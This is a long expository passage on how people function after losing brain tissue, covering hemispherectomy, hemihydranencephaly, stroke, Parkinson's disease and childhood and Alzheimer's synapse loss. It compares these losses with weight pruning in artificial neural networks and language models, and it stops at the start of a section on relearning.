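A scan of someone with hydrocephalus can leave it unclear how much brain tissue they have lost. The loss is much clearer after a hemispherectomy, in which a surgeon removes one cerebral hemisphere or disconnects it from the rest of the brain. Most people who had the operation as children can walk and talk, and their families are usually glad they had it. But few of them score in the normal range on intelligence tests, and nearly all have a weak hand and cannot see to one side.

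Surgeons may remove the whole hemisphere, remove only its cortex, or, in a hemispherotomy, leave most of the tissue in place and cut its connections. All three operations spare the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the cerebellum. A person with "half a brain" has therefore lost half of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or about 9% of all the neurons in the brain.

### Intelligence before and after surgery

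*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) followed up patients who had a hemispherectomy at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. The researchers tested 71 of the 79 patients, on average 5.4 years after surgery, and had earlier IQ scores for 53 of them. The average age at surgery was 7.2 years.

Some of the children had Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere, and their seizures began at about age six. Others had cortical dysplasia, in which part of the cortex forms abnormally before birth. A few had strokes or malformed blood vessels from birth.

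| Cause of the seizures | Children tested twice | Average IQ before | Average IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes or malformed vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

Across all 53 children, average IQ fell from about 68 to about 66. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of them. Of the others, 11 declined and 8 improved.

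A child whose score stays steady is still learning, because these tests compare children with others of the same age. One measure that Pulsifer and colleagues used, the developmental quotient, is a child's developmental age as a percentage of their actual age. A child whose quotient stays at 40 has the skills of a two-year-old at age five and of a four-year-old at age ten. This child makes real progress with one hemisphere but falls further behind each year.

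The two-point difference in IQ before and after surgery doesn't show how much a person would lose with half of a healthy cortex. These children were already far below average before the operation, and in some of them the removed half was causing seizures many times a day. That half was probably doing little useful work and may have been disrupting the other. The neuropsychologist Lynn Paul told Grens that the healthier hemisphere already does extra work before surgery. The comparison also leaves out what would have happened without the operation. Rasmussen syndrome usually causes a steep mental decline, which surgery appears to halt.

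In the children with Rasmussen syndrome, the disease had done nearly all the damage to word comprehension before surgery. On a test of understanding words, those who lost the left hemisphere averaged 68.9 before the operation and 68.7 after it, and those who lost the right averaged 85.4 before and 90.4 after. Someone who saw only the later scores could easily blame the surgery for the effects of the disease. The operation may have reduced these children's ability to name things, since their average on a test of spoken vocabulary fell from 89.3 to 82.0.

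Newer and larger groups of patients also have low scores. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 296 children. Only 11% scored above 85, compared with about 84% of the general population. Another 16% scored from 70 to 84, 22% from 55 to 69, and 51% below 55, compared with about one person in 740 normally. The researchers could not compare these scores with scores from before surgery, so they don't show whether the operation helped or harmed. *The spectrum of long-term cognitive and functional outcome after hemispherectomy in childhood* reports a median IQ of 61 among the 22 people tested in a Dutch group, with a range from 45 to 82. They could still learn, remember and pay attention.

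*Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) reports IQs from 42 to 98 in 35 people, some of them more than 20 years past surgery. The group excludes patients who do not speak, have a badly malformed remaining hemisphere, or were developing slowly before their seizures began. Even with these exclusions, which favor better outcomes, the highest IQ was slightly below the population average of 100.

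### The hand and half the visual field

Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives what both eyes see in the opposite half of the visual field. A person without a right hemisphere usually has a weak left hand and sees nothing to the left of the point they are looking at.

Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy*, assessed movement and speech in 455 children from five hospitals. About 77% could walk unaided and 68% could speak, but only 8%, and none of the 61 with Rasmussen syndrome, could deliberately grasp something with the affected hand. Walking recovers better because muscles near the trunk receive signals from both hemispheres, while the fingers depend almost entirely on the opposite hemisphere. According to Practical Neurology's *Epilepsy Essentials*, the affected hand often becomes a "helper hand"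 that can steady an object while the good hand does the fine work.

Moosa, Gupta and Bingaman report in *Functional Outcomes After Pediatric Hemispherectomy* that before surgery, almost all their patients at the Cleveland Clinic already had one weak side and no useful movement in that hand. When they asked families how limb strength had changed after surgery, 54% reported no change, 36.5% said it was worse and 9.5% said it was better.

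The loss from hemispherectomy is clearer in patients who can still use the affected hand before surgery. In a study of 47 adults and adolescents, all six patients with better hand function before surgery lost some of it, according to NeurologyLive's *Hemispherectomy similarly safe and effective in adults and children with epilepsy*. So did all four patients whose scans showed little or no shrinkage of the cerebral peduncle, a bundle in the brainstem that carries movement signals down from the cortex. A bundle of normal size suggests that the hemisphere was still controlling movement, and that surgery removed functions the other hemisphere had not taken over.

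Nearly all patients lose sight on one side, but this loss is less obvious. Granovetter, Cline and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Outcomes of Pediatric Hemispheric Surgery*, collected reports from the guardians of 200 patients, 94% of whom were newly diagnosed with a condition affecting vision after surgery. In the Cleveland group, only 24% of families reported new visual symptoms, and Moosa and colleagues say that patients got used to the missing half of their visual field and learned to avoid accidents. A person can therefore lose half their visual field and still seem to their family to function well.

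Granovetter and colleagues also found that 86% of the patients were newly diagnosed with a condition affecting movement and 73% with one affecting thinking. Some of these problems may have existed before surgery, because half the patients had surgery by age four, too young to be diagnosed with a difficulty in writing or arithmetic. Even so, 99% of guardians said that the patient's quality of life had improved. Most of the children had been having several seizures a day, and 86% became seizure-free.

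### School, work and daily living

Moosa and colleagues followed up 125 of the 186 children who had the operation at their hospital between 1997 and 2009, an average of six years later, and analysed data from 115. About 70% spoke well enough for ordinary conversation, but only 42% of those over six could read satisfactorily. Of the 81 school-age children, five attended an ordinary school without help and another 48 attended one with help. Five of the 24 patients over 18 had paid work.

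Patients' happiness is not closely related to these results. Pulsifer and colleagues asked patients to rate their lives from 0 to 10 using a row of faces. Of the 41 who answered, 20 chose the highest rating and none chose one below 5. Their most common complaint was about physical limits, such as being unable to ride a bicycle or use scissors easily. But the 30 patients who did not answer had an average IQ of 44, compared with 71 for those who did, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the most disabled patients feel about their lives.

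Patients' own reports can also miss practical difficulties. Paul compared teenage and adult patients' ratings of their own everyday skills with ratings by people who knew them. The patients rated themselves above average, but the others rated them as impaired overall and in practical matters. The largest gaps were in self-care, running a home and work. Paul suspects that patients who don't notice these problems may find it harder to work around a weak hand or a missing half of the visual field.

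The results for executive function, which includes planning, self-control and getting started on tasks, look better. Paul's summary of this work, including Kowalski, Brown and colleagues' *Daily executive functioning in adults with pediatric hemispherectomy* (2025), puts the adults in the typical range overall. He takes this as a sign of real compensation, not just optimism. However, adults with higher IQs reported more problems than those with lower IQs, as would be expected if the less able patients were less aware of their difficulties. *Delineating behavioral and mental health outcomes following childhood hemispheric surgery*, which looked at a broader group, concluded that most patients have executive and social deficits.

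### Takeover by the other hemisphere

Language, which depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most adults, gives the best evidence that one hemisphere can take over work from the other. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children in Paris who had their left hemisphere surgically disconnected between the ages of four and eight. All six regained speech, and their understanding of language returned to the normal range after three to eight years. They remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing words quickly.

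The right hemisphere may manage this because it is more involved in language in young children than in adults. The left hemisphere's dominance for language is usually established by the age of five or six. Visual recognition also becomes more specialised with age. Both hemispheres respond to faces early in childhood, and the left becomes biased towards words and the right towards faces only as children learn to read. A child who loses one hemisphere early therefore keeps one that already shared some of its functions.

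A group at the University of Pittsburgh tested 40 people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. According to ZME Science's *As children these people literally lost half their brains*, participants saw pairs of similar faces, or pairs of words such as "soap" and "soup", for a fraction of a second and judged whether the two were the same. They averaged over 80% on both tasks, less than 10 percentage points below people with two hemispheres, whichever hemisphere they had lost. The headline of the National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022) is fair, but guessing would score 50% on such a test. A patient who scored 83%, for example, would be 33 points above chance, about four-fifths of the 42 points for a control who scored 92%.

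The remaining tissue can respond normally in a brain scan and still not support normal recognition. Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, scanned nine patients who had lost the visual recognition area on one side. A region that can tell individual faces apart responds less when the same face appears repeatedly than when the faces change. The patients' remaining area showed as large a drop as the same area in healthy people, and it also responded normally to faces, objects and words as categories. Yet the patients were worse than healthy people at recognising faces and objects, though not words. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, as either can do the job alone but less well.

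Studies of adults fit this pattern. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* covers 64 patients with damage to this part of the brain and argues that damage to one side always causes some impairment, but always less than the same amount of damage spread over both sides. Even word recognition is less one-sided than textbooks suggest. *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions* describes six stroke patients who had trouble only with words, three of whom had damage only on the right.

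### Six adults with one hemisphere

Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, looked for changes across the whole remaining hemisphere. They chose six adults who were doing unusually well after childhood surgery, so their scores show how well people can do after it, not how well they typically do.

| Hemisphere removed | Cause | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
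|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Rasmussen syndrome | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | Rasmussen syndrome | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| Right | Rasmussen syndrome | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Right | Cortical dysplasia | 3 months | 91 | 72 |

Each adult rested in a scanner while the researchers recorded activity in 200 patches of cortex. In healthy people, patches whose activity rises and falls together form a standard set of networks, such as one for vision and another for attention. The six adults had the same networks, and the links within each were about as strong as in 1,482 healthy people. The links between different networks were stronger than usual, and in four of the six adults they were stronger than in 95% of the healthy group.

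Kliemann and colleagues suggest that these stronger links between networks may be how the brain reorganises. A later study, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, makes that less certain. Researchers also scanned the hemisphere that surgeons had disconnected but left in the skull, and found the stronger links there, not in the working hemisphere. Tissue that has lost its contact with the senses and the body cannot be compensating for anything, so stronger links may sometimes just result from the injury.

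### Crowding

All six adults scored higher on verbal tests than on perceptual ones, with averages of about 106 and 85. Such gaps are common after hemispherectomy. The usual explanation for people who have lost the left hemisphere is crowding, in which the right hemisphere takes on language, leaving less capacity for the visual and spatial skills it normally handles.

Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, tested 22 people after hemispherotomy and classed them as showing crowding if their verbal IQ was at least 10 points higher than their performance IQ, which measures non-verbal skills. People with crowding typically scored 85.5 on verbal IQ and 64.5 on performance IQ, while the rest typically scored 71.5 and 73.5. The scores add up to 150 for the first group and 145 for the second, as if both had about the same capacity but divided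 it differently. That is the pattern we would expect from crowding, though the groups are small and adding the scores is a crude comparison.

The scans gave some support too. The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that links the main language areas in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere has a matching bundle. Among people who had lost the left hemisphere, the fibres in the right bundle appeared more strongly aligned in those with crowding. But only 12 people had left-sided surgery and none had a scan beforehand, so the difference may have existed before language moved.

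A gap between the scores doesn't prove crowding. Four of Kliemann and colleagues' six adults had lost the right hemisphere, so their left hemisphere could keep its usual functions, and their visual skills could be weak because the right hemisphere was gone. *Growing up without a right hemisphere* (Smith and Young, 2026) describes a boy who lost his at six months. He then had years without seizures, which should have given his left hemisphere about the best chance to learn visual and spatial tasks, but he was still impaired on them at six and at ten. This is one child, but his case suggests that the right hemisphere is better able to learn language than the left is to learn spatial skills.

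The Johns Hopkins results are consistent with either hemisphere being short of room. Children with Rasmussen syndrome averaged 68.6 on a test of copying shapes if they had lost the left hemisphere and 69.0 if they had lost the right. But those who had kept the left hemisphere did much better in language. Copying also depends on hand control, however, and a child who was right-handed before losing the left hemisphere has to draw with the left hand.

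### People who never had the region

Seizures and drugs complicate every hemispherectomy study. They matter much less in hemihydranencephaly, a very rare condition in which one hemisphere dies before birth, probably because an artery to it closes. Fluid fills the space. The other hemisphere, the brainstem and the cerebellum usually survive. Pavone, Nigro and colleagues collected nine cases in *Hemihydranencephaly* (2013).

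Three of the nine had no intellectual disability, three had a mild or moderate one, and one had a severe one. Intellectual ability wasn't reported for the other two. One man learned at 36 that he had no left hemisphere. He had normal language and had had only one seizure, but scored only 64 out of 85 on a test of movement. A boy whom Pavone and colleagues followed for ten years had an IQ of 45 when he was small and 72 at the age of 12. All the patients who were fully described had some weakness on one side of the body.

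These outcomes are better on average than those after hemispherectomy, which fits the idea that much of the disability in the surgical groups comes from the disease. But doctors are more likely to write up a surprising case than a predictable one, and nine is a small sample.

Very early loss can also spare abilities that later surgery takes away. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, a person born with one hemisphere can develop maps of both halves of the visual field in it. Children who lose a hemisphere after birth generally don't regain the missing half of their visual field. Even loss before birth doesn't always spare the whole field, since the boy in Pavone and colleagues' study had lost part of it on one side.

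The same review mentions a woman who speaks English and Russian and grew up without a left temporal lobe, which normally contains a large part of the language system. The review uses her as an example of people who lack a frontal lobe, but her left frontal lobe was intact. Scans showed that her right hemisphere processed language and that her left frontal lobe hardly responded to it. Apparently a healthy language area does not develop its usual role if the region it normally works with is missing.

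The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, eight times as many as a hemispherectomy removes. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who was born without one. She did not walk unaided until she was about seven, and her speech was hard to understand until about six. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she was married and had a daughter. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with only a few inputs each, and the structure mainly fine-tunes what other regions do. The number of neurons lost is therefore a poor guide to how disabled a person will be.

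### Losing a hemisphere as an adult

An adult stroke is the closest case to removing a healthy hemisphere, because the tissue was usually working normally until it died. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere at 39, when a clot blocked the artery that supplied it. The dying tissue swelled so much that surgeons had to open his skull to relieve the pressure.

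Two years later he could walk with a cane, but he had lost the left half of his visual field and his left side was weak and stiff. After three years he went back to work part-time as a graphic designer. When the researchers tested him at 45, his speech was fluent and most of his scores were at the low end of normal. But he scored only 8 out of 20 at recognising pictures from fragments, where the average was 13, and 2 out of 5 on the visual and spatial part of a general test. His remaining hemisphere had the same stronger links between networks that Kliemann and colleagues saw, though nobody had scanned him before the stroke.

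He is an exceptional case. In three European trials of the same emergency operation, with a total of 93 patients, 78% of those who had it were alive a year later, compared with 29% of those who did not. Only 43% of those who had it were left with moderate disability or less. He was also lucky to lose the right hemisphere. An adult whose left hemisphere dies usually has severe and lasting aphasia, whereas the children in Paris regained speech after losing their left hemispheres.

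### Age at injury and age at surgery

The hemispherectomy studies don't support a simple rule that earlier loss leads to a better outcome. In the 2025 group of 296 children, those whose epilepsy began later were more likely to function at a higher level. Paul also found greater impairment in people whose seizures began earlier. In the registry that Granovetter and colleagues studied, age at surgery predicted almost nothing, except that patients who had surgery later were more likely to develop depression. Among the 455 children in the 2023 study, those who were older at surgery were more likely to speak.

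This is partly because children who fall ill earlier have different diseases. At Johns Hopkins, seizures began in the first year of life in 24 of the 27 children with cortical dysplasia but in only one of the 37 with Rasmussen syndrome. The children with dysplasia had an average IQ of 37 after surgery. Dysplasia is a fault in how the cortex forms, so it is likely to affect both hemispheres to some degree, and years of seizures may then disrupt learning in the healthier one. In the 2025 study, visible abnormalities in the remaining hemisphere roughly halved a child's odds of functioning at a higher level.

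Early damage looks less harmful when the other hemisphere is healthy. *Epilepsy Essentials* notes that people who had a stroke around birth usually have less weakness after hemispherectomy, presumably because control of movement had already shifted to the other side. Age at injury and the health of the remaining tissue seem to matter more than age at surgery, because in many patients the removed hemisphere had already stopped contributing.

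Continuing seizures are the most consistent warning sign of a poor outcome. Moosa and colleagues found that freedom from seizures was the best single predictor of walking, speech, reading and behaviour. They offer three possible reasons. The remaining hemisphere may be free to learn once the seizures stop, patients may think better with fewer drugs, or returning seizures may be a sign that the remaining hemisphere was never healthy. Their study had no control group and could not distinguish between these explanations.

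Doctors face a dilemma when Rasmussen syndrome affects the left side of the brain. Varadkar and Tisdall explain that operating early may push language to the right hemisphere while the brain is most adaptable. Waiting may let language move there naturally, but the child's cognition declines during the wait. Repeated scans can sometimes show that language has already moved.

### Slow loss and its limits

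Rasmussen syndrome also helps to explain why such a drastic operation can change so little. The surgery completes a loss that has been under way for months or years, during which the other hemisphere has been learning. Similarly, in animal experiments, removing a region in two operations some weeks apart often does less harm than removing it in one. A stroke is sudden, so the other hemisphere has to do this learning afterwards, in a patient who may be unable to speak or stand.

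Slow loss can hide damage as well as allow recovery. In Parkinson's disease, for example, symptoms appear late. The cells that die supply the chemical dopamine to areas that control movement. Until about half of them have died, or a third on some estimates, the surviving cells make up for the loss by releasing more dopamine, and the cells that receive it become more sensitive.

If each surviving cell can double its output, half the cells can still supply 100% of the normal amount, but 40% can supply only 80%, and 20% only 40%. The patient seems well for years and then gets worse with each further loss, although the disease has not sped up. This compensation works because the cells all deliver much the same signal, so the survivors can make up for lost cells by delivering more of it. It wouldn't work in an area where each cell carries different information.

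## Which kinds of brain loss resemble pruning, and where does the analogy fail?

People with Parkinson's disease can move normally for years because the dying cells all send much the same signal. Most injuries destroy less uniform tissue, so each kind of loss needs its own comparison with an artificial network. The table pairs the main kinds with the closest change an engineer can make to a network.

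| Loss in the brain | Nearest operation on a network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic pruning in childhood | Gradual weight pruning during training | The brain is very sparse from the start |
| Synapse loss in Alzheimer's disease | Deleting weights regardless of importance | Some regions lose far more than others, and neurons die later |
| Stroke in an adult | Deleting a block of units from a trained network at once | The lost block usually has a particular job |
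| Hemispherectomy after years of disease | Deleting half the units after gradual damage and relearning | The remaining half may also be diseased |
| Hemispherectomy in infancy | Training a network with half the units | The remaining half lacks some inputs and outputs |
| Hydrocephalus | Cutting some long-range connections and few units | Compression has no counterpart |

Pressure in hydrocephalus moves neurons closer together, but the units of an ordinary artificial network have no positions, so squeezing has no equivalent there. If most of a patient's cortex has survived in a thin layer, as it had in the rat R222, the case doesn't show how much of a brain a person can do without.

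### Synapses lost in childhood

Huttenlocher counted synapses in the frontal cortex of 21 people who died at ages from birth to 90. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) reports that synaptic density peaked at one to two years of age, about 50% above the adult average of 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre. It then fell until about age 16, while neuron density fell only slightly.

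The timing rested on very few brains. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* notes that only one came from a person between the ages of 7 and 25. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, filled part of this gap by counting spines, the small bumps on a neuron's branches that receive most of its excitatory signals. They studied one area near the front of the brain in people from newborn to age 91. Spine density in childhood was two to three times the adult level and did not settle at that level until about age 30.

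If synapses peak at 50% above the adult level, a third of them disappear, and if they peak at two to three times that level, half to two-thirds do. Other estimates fall between these, such as the loss of about 40% from childhood through adolescence given in *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III*. The timing also varies by region. According to *Prefrontal cortex development and its implications in mental illness*, synapse density in the middle part of the prefrontal cortex peaks at about three and a half years of age, later than elsewhere in the cortex.

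Losing about half the connections while keeping nearly all the neurons is close to weight pruning at 50% sparsity, which reduces language models' performance relatively little. But the brain loses these connections while it is still learning, and Petanjek and colleagues note that people learn most in the same years that their synapse numbers fall. The closest match is therefore the gradual pruning that Gale and colleagues applied during training.

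Counting synapses in post-mortem brains can't show which ones disappeared, so the counts don't prove that the brain removes synapses according to their importance. Some evidence of selection comes from the junctions between nerves and muscles, where a synapse tends to grow stronger or disappear depending on its initial strength.

### Why grow synapses and then remove them?

Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin (1998), in *Synaptic Pruning in Development*, studied a network that stores patterns and recalls them from imperfect cues. When energy limits the number and strength of synapses, the network remembers most if it first grows extra synapses and then deletes the weakest. They also proved that an older explanation of pruning, that it removes mistaken connections, is wrong if synapses are Hebbian, meaning that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together.

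In a companion analysis, the best policy with no limit on synapses was to keep every one unchanged. Pruning helps only because synapses use resources, which is also why engineers prune. Growing extra synapses first is useful because learning can then show which ones are worth keeping. A network that started with the final number would be stuck with the connections it began with.

The brain has no engineer to rank its synapses. Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Neuronal Regulation Implements Efficient Synaptic Pruning*, showed that neurons could do the job without any overall plan. Their model repeats two steps. In the first, every synapse weakens a little:

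W′ = W − W^α × η

Here W is the synapse's strength, η is a small random amount, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the loss depends on strength. In the second step, the neuron multiplies the strengths of all its synapses by the same factor, chosen to restore its usual total input. Experiments have found that real neurons make this kind of adjustment.

Suppose a neuron has four equally active synapses with strengths of 5, 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 10. If α is 0, each synapse loses the same amount in each round, say 0.5. The total falls to 8, and to restore it to 10 the neuron multiplies each strength by 1.25, giving 5.63, 3.13, 0.63 and 0.63. After a second round the strengths are 6.41, 3.28, 0.16 and 0.16. In the third round the two weak synapses vanish, and the other two grow to 6.80 and 3.20. The neuron has removed its weakest synapses using only its own total input.

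If α is 1, each synapse instead loses strength in proportion to how strong it is. Taking 20% from each and multiplying by 1.25 would return all four to their original strengths, so only the random part of η changes them, and over time they drift away from their learned strengths. The model also needs a maximum synaptic strength. If it is too high, a few synapses grow so much that the neuron loses too many others, and if it is too low, the surviving synapses can take too few different values.

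Memory was best with ceilings that caused the loss of 40–60% of the synapses, about the share that children lose. A network that lost synapses at random collapsed after losing only about 20%.

The rule is a form of magnitude pruning, which ruined LLaMA-2-7B's performance at 60% sparsity. The rule works in the memory network partly because its units are either on or off, so no input is a hundred times larger than the others, as some are in language models. Real neurons fire at varying rates, and nobody has shown that connection strength alone is a good enough guide to which of their connections can be removed.

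Navlakha, Barth and Bar-Joseph (2015), in *Decreasing-Rate Pruning Optimizes the Construction of Efficient and Robust Distributed Networks*, measured how fast synapses disappear in young mice. They took electron microscope images of the patch of cortex that handles one whisker, the same whisker in all 41 mice, and trained software to find the synapses. The average image held 3.30 synapses at 19 days of age and 1.64 at 40 days. About 40% of the synapses disappeared in the first ten days after synapse numbers peaked, and 11% in the next ten.

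They then tested this timetable on simulated networks that carry messages between points. One method began with far too many links and repeatedly removed those that carried the fewest messages. Another began with the fewest links that would join every point and added shortcuts along busy routes. When each point ended up with two links on average, messages in the pruned networks took routes less than a quarter as long as in the grown ones. The pruned networks also had over 20 times as many alternative routes if a link failed. Removing links quickly at first and slowly later made routes 20% more efficient than removing them at a constant rate.

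Gradual pruning of language models follows a similar timetable, with the largest cuts first. The resemblance is suggestive, but Navlakha and colleagues say they were not trying to model how the brain processes information. Their networks only had to deliver messages, and a second route is nearly always useful for that.

Overgrowth may also simply speed up development. In a computer model described in *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development*, growing extra synapses lets a network settle into a stable set of connections sooner. Too much overgrowth can have lasting effects, raising energy use and making the network worse at telling inputs apart.

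### Synapses lost in Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease also removes many synapses, but no one has shown that it spares the important ones. *Synapse loss in frontal cortex biopsies in Alzheimer's disease* (1990) describes frontal lobe tissue from eight living patients with mild to moderate disease. They had fewer synapses than people of the same age without the disease, and the patients with fewer synapses scored lower on a short test of mental abilities.

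The remaining synapses were larger, so the total area of contact between neurons had not changed. Patients who had died with the disease had even fewer synapses, and the remaining ones had not grown any further, so the total area of contact had fallen.

If larger synapses are stronger, this growth resembles the compensation in the memory network that Rowan studied. It has the same limit, because strengthening the surviving connections can't recover lost information.

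In Alzheimer's disease, synapse counts follow patients' mental decline better than the better-known signs, the protein deposits called plaques and tangles. *Physical basis of cognitive alterations in Alzheimer's disease* (1991) compared 15 patients with 9 people whose brains were normal, and found that scores on three mental tests correlated only weakly with plaques and tangles but strongly with synapse density. A formula combining synapse density in two regions with the number of plaques in one region had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on a dementia scale. That figure is probably too high, because a statistical procedure picked the three measures from a longer list using data from only 24 people, and mixing patients with healthy people makes any difference between the groups look like a strong trend.

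Larger studies of living patients support the link. Brain scans can now trace SV2A, a protein found in nearly all synapses. In *Synaptic density and cognitive performance in Alzheimer's disease* (2022), which scanned 45 people with early Alzheimer's, the SV2A signal predicted mental test scores better than grey matter volume did. *SV2A PET imaging in human neurodegenerative diseases* describes a smaller study in which the signal from the hippocampus was 41% lower in patients, although the hippocampus had shrunk by only 22%. *In vivo PET of synaptic density as potential diagnostic marker* reports a smaller loss of about 10% across most of the cortex.

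These figures might help to explain why Rowan's memory network could lose about half its units, apparently more than patients lose, before it failed. Volume may understate the loss of connections. If synapse density had fallen by 41% in a hippocampus that had also shrunk by 22%, the share of synapses lost would be

1 − (0.59 × 0.78) = 54%

Shrinkage itself lowers the scan signal somewhat, so the true figure would probably lie between 41% and 54%.

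Post-mortem counts don't fit this explanation, however. Bouwman, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct regional patterns of synaptic vulnerability across hippocampal and parahippocampal subregions*, counted synapses in 28 patients, mostly at a late stage, and 17 people without the disease. After adjusting for tissue thinning, they found a 14% loss in two regions next to the hippocampus but no clear loss in the hippocampus itself. Patients with fewer synapses in the hippocampus and nearby regions still tended to have worse dementia (correlation strengths of 0.48 to 0.67). The scans may be one reason for the conflict. Young, King and colleagues (2025), in *Using high-resolution array tomography to validate the use of synaptic vesicle glycoprotein*, note that a weaker signal could mean fewer synapses or less of the protein in each one.

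Even the highest of these losses is no greater than the share of synapses a healthy child loses while learning to read, reason and plan. The same contrast appears in Chechik and colleagues' network, which still works after losing half its synapses if the weakest are removed, but fails after losing a fifth at random. This contrast is probably the best evidence from the brain for the idea behind pruning, that which connections are lost matters more than how many.

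Synapse loss in Alzheimer's disease resembles weight deletion, but the disease also damages the fibres of surviving neurons and eventually kills neurons. According to *Plasma vesicle-associated membrane protein 2 and glial fibrillary acidic protein*, synapse loss comes before neuron loss, and the brain can compensate for it at first. The analogy therefore fits best early in the disease, when the effects are hardest to see.

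### Who chooses what goes?

A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied, whereas pruning removes connections selected because the network can work without them. Unselective damage does more harm to artificial networks, as Lusch and colleagues found when they randomly damaged a digit-reading network. The 90% sparsity reported for pruned networks therefore can't be used to estimate how large a stroke a person can withstand.

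Hemispherectomy is partly selective, like pruning, because the hemisphere that surgeons remove is diseased and contributes little. Hawks cites an examination of tissue removed from 37 patients, which found malformations in 14, damage from old strokes in another six, and essentially normal tissue in only two. But an engineer picks weights that were never important, whereas these hemispheres would have been important if they had been healthy. Good recovery after the operation is evidence that a person can do without a diseased hemisphere whose functions have already moved elsewhere, but not that a person can do without a healthy one.

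### Lost neurons and lost rank

A synapse that disappears is one weight set to zero. A neuron that dies takes a whole row and column with it, and with them some of the network's rank. A small matrix shows how much worse it is to lose a hemisphere. Let the top left block be the connections within one hemisphere, and the bottom right block the connections within the other:

```
2  1  0  0
1  2  0  0
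0  0  3  1
0  0  1  3
```

The zeros mean the hemispheres don't connect to each other. The matrix has rank 4, so its four outputs determine all four inputs. Setting the bottom right block to zero removes the second hemisphere. The last two outputs are then zero whatever the input, and the rank is 2.

Deleting the four 1s instead removes just as many weights, but each row still has one weight in a column of its own, and the rank stays at 4. In general, if A and B are the two blocks,

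rank(W) = rank(A) + rank(B)

so losing a hemisphere removes all the rank of its block, however many weights the other one has to spare. The real hemispheres do connect, mostly through the corpus callosum, which would put some numbers in place of the zeros. This doesn't rescue the rank, because those connections have lost one of their two ends. A surviving block with two rows can't have a rank above 2.

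How much this matters depends on what the inputs carry. If both hemispheres receive the same two signals, the four inputs are s₁, s₂, s₁ and s₂, and the lost hemisphere was processing duplicates. The surviving outputs, 2s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + 2s₂, are enough to work out both signals. If the second hemisphere instead receives two signals of its own, t₁ and t₂, the surviving outputs contain no information about them, and retraining the first block cannot recover them.

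Recovery after hemispherectomy follows much the same pattern. Language, face recognition and walking, which draw on both hemispheres in young children, recover fairly well. Sight on one side and control of one hand's fingers depend almost entirely on the lost hemisphere and usually don't recover.

Rank is a crude description of a brain, because neurons send signals round in loops and don't simply add up their inputs. Even so, tissue cannot learn from a signal that never reaches it, so the wiring has to change. A person born with one hemisphere can develop maps of both halves of the visual field in that hemisphere because fibres take new routes before birth. In the example, this rerouting would add t₁ and t₂ to the inputs of the first block. Weight pruning cannot do this, since it only deletes connections and adjusts those that remain.

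Losing scattered synapses is unlikely to reduce the rank of the brain's connection matrix much. If connections are placed at random, a matrix with 86 billion rows, one per neuron, needs only about 25 connections in each row to avoid empty columns, and a typical neuron has thousands. Any harm from synapse loss in Alzheimer's disease probably comes from distorting signals rather than blocking whole directions, at least until neurons begin to die.

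### Which region can take over?

In most layers of an artificial network, every unit receives the same inputs, so any unit can in principle learn the job of any other. Brain regions receive different inputs and send their outputs to different places. A region can replace another only if it already receives the right signals or can be made to receive them.

Kaiser (2020), in *Functional compensation after lesions*, used a result in cats to test whether wiring predicts which region takes over after a lesion. If kittens lose their main visual areas in the first weeks after birth, a nearby region called PMLS takes over some of their functions. Some of its neurons begin to respond to the orientation of lines, which they did not do before. Kaiser used a map of 1,139 connections between 65 regions of the cat's brain to look for the region whose wiring was most similar to that of the lost areas.

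Counting the direct connections each region shares with the lost areas narrowly picked the wrong region, 21a, which scored 0.525 against 0.512 for PMLS. The score is the number of connections two regions have in common, divided by the number that at least one of them has. A second measure, which places all 65 regions in a three-dimensional space according to the whole pattern of connections, put PMLS closest to the lost areas, at a distance of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for 21a.

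This is one success in one species. Nobody seems to have checked whether 21a also compensates, so the narrow miss may not have been a miss. The result does show that a replacement area need not have nearly the same connections as the lost areas, since PMLS shared only about half its direct connections with them and the young brain could still use it.

The finding suggests that one reason some small strokes are so disabling is that no other region has similar enough wiring to take over, even though the brain may have plenty of spare synapses elsewhere. A pruning figure for a whole network doesn't show whether the spare weights are where the network needs them.

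### Relearning without the original lessons

Engineers retrain a pruned network under ideal conditions. They take it out of use, show it examples like those it first learned from, and give it the right answer each time.

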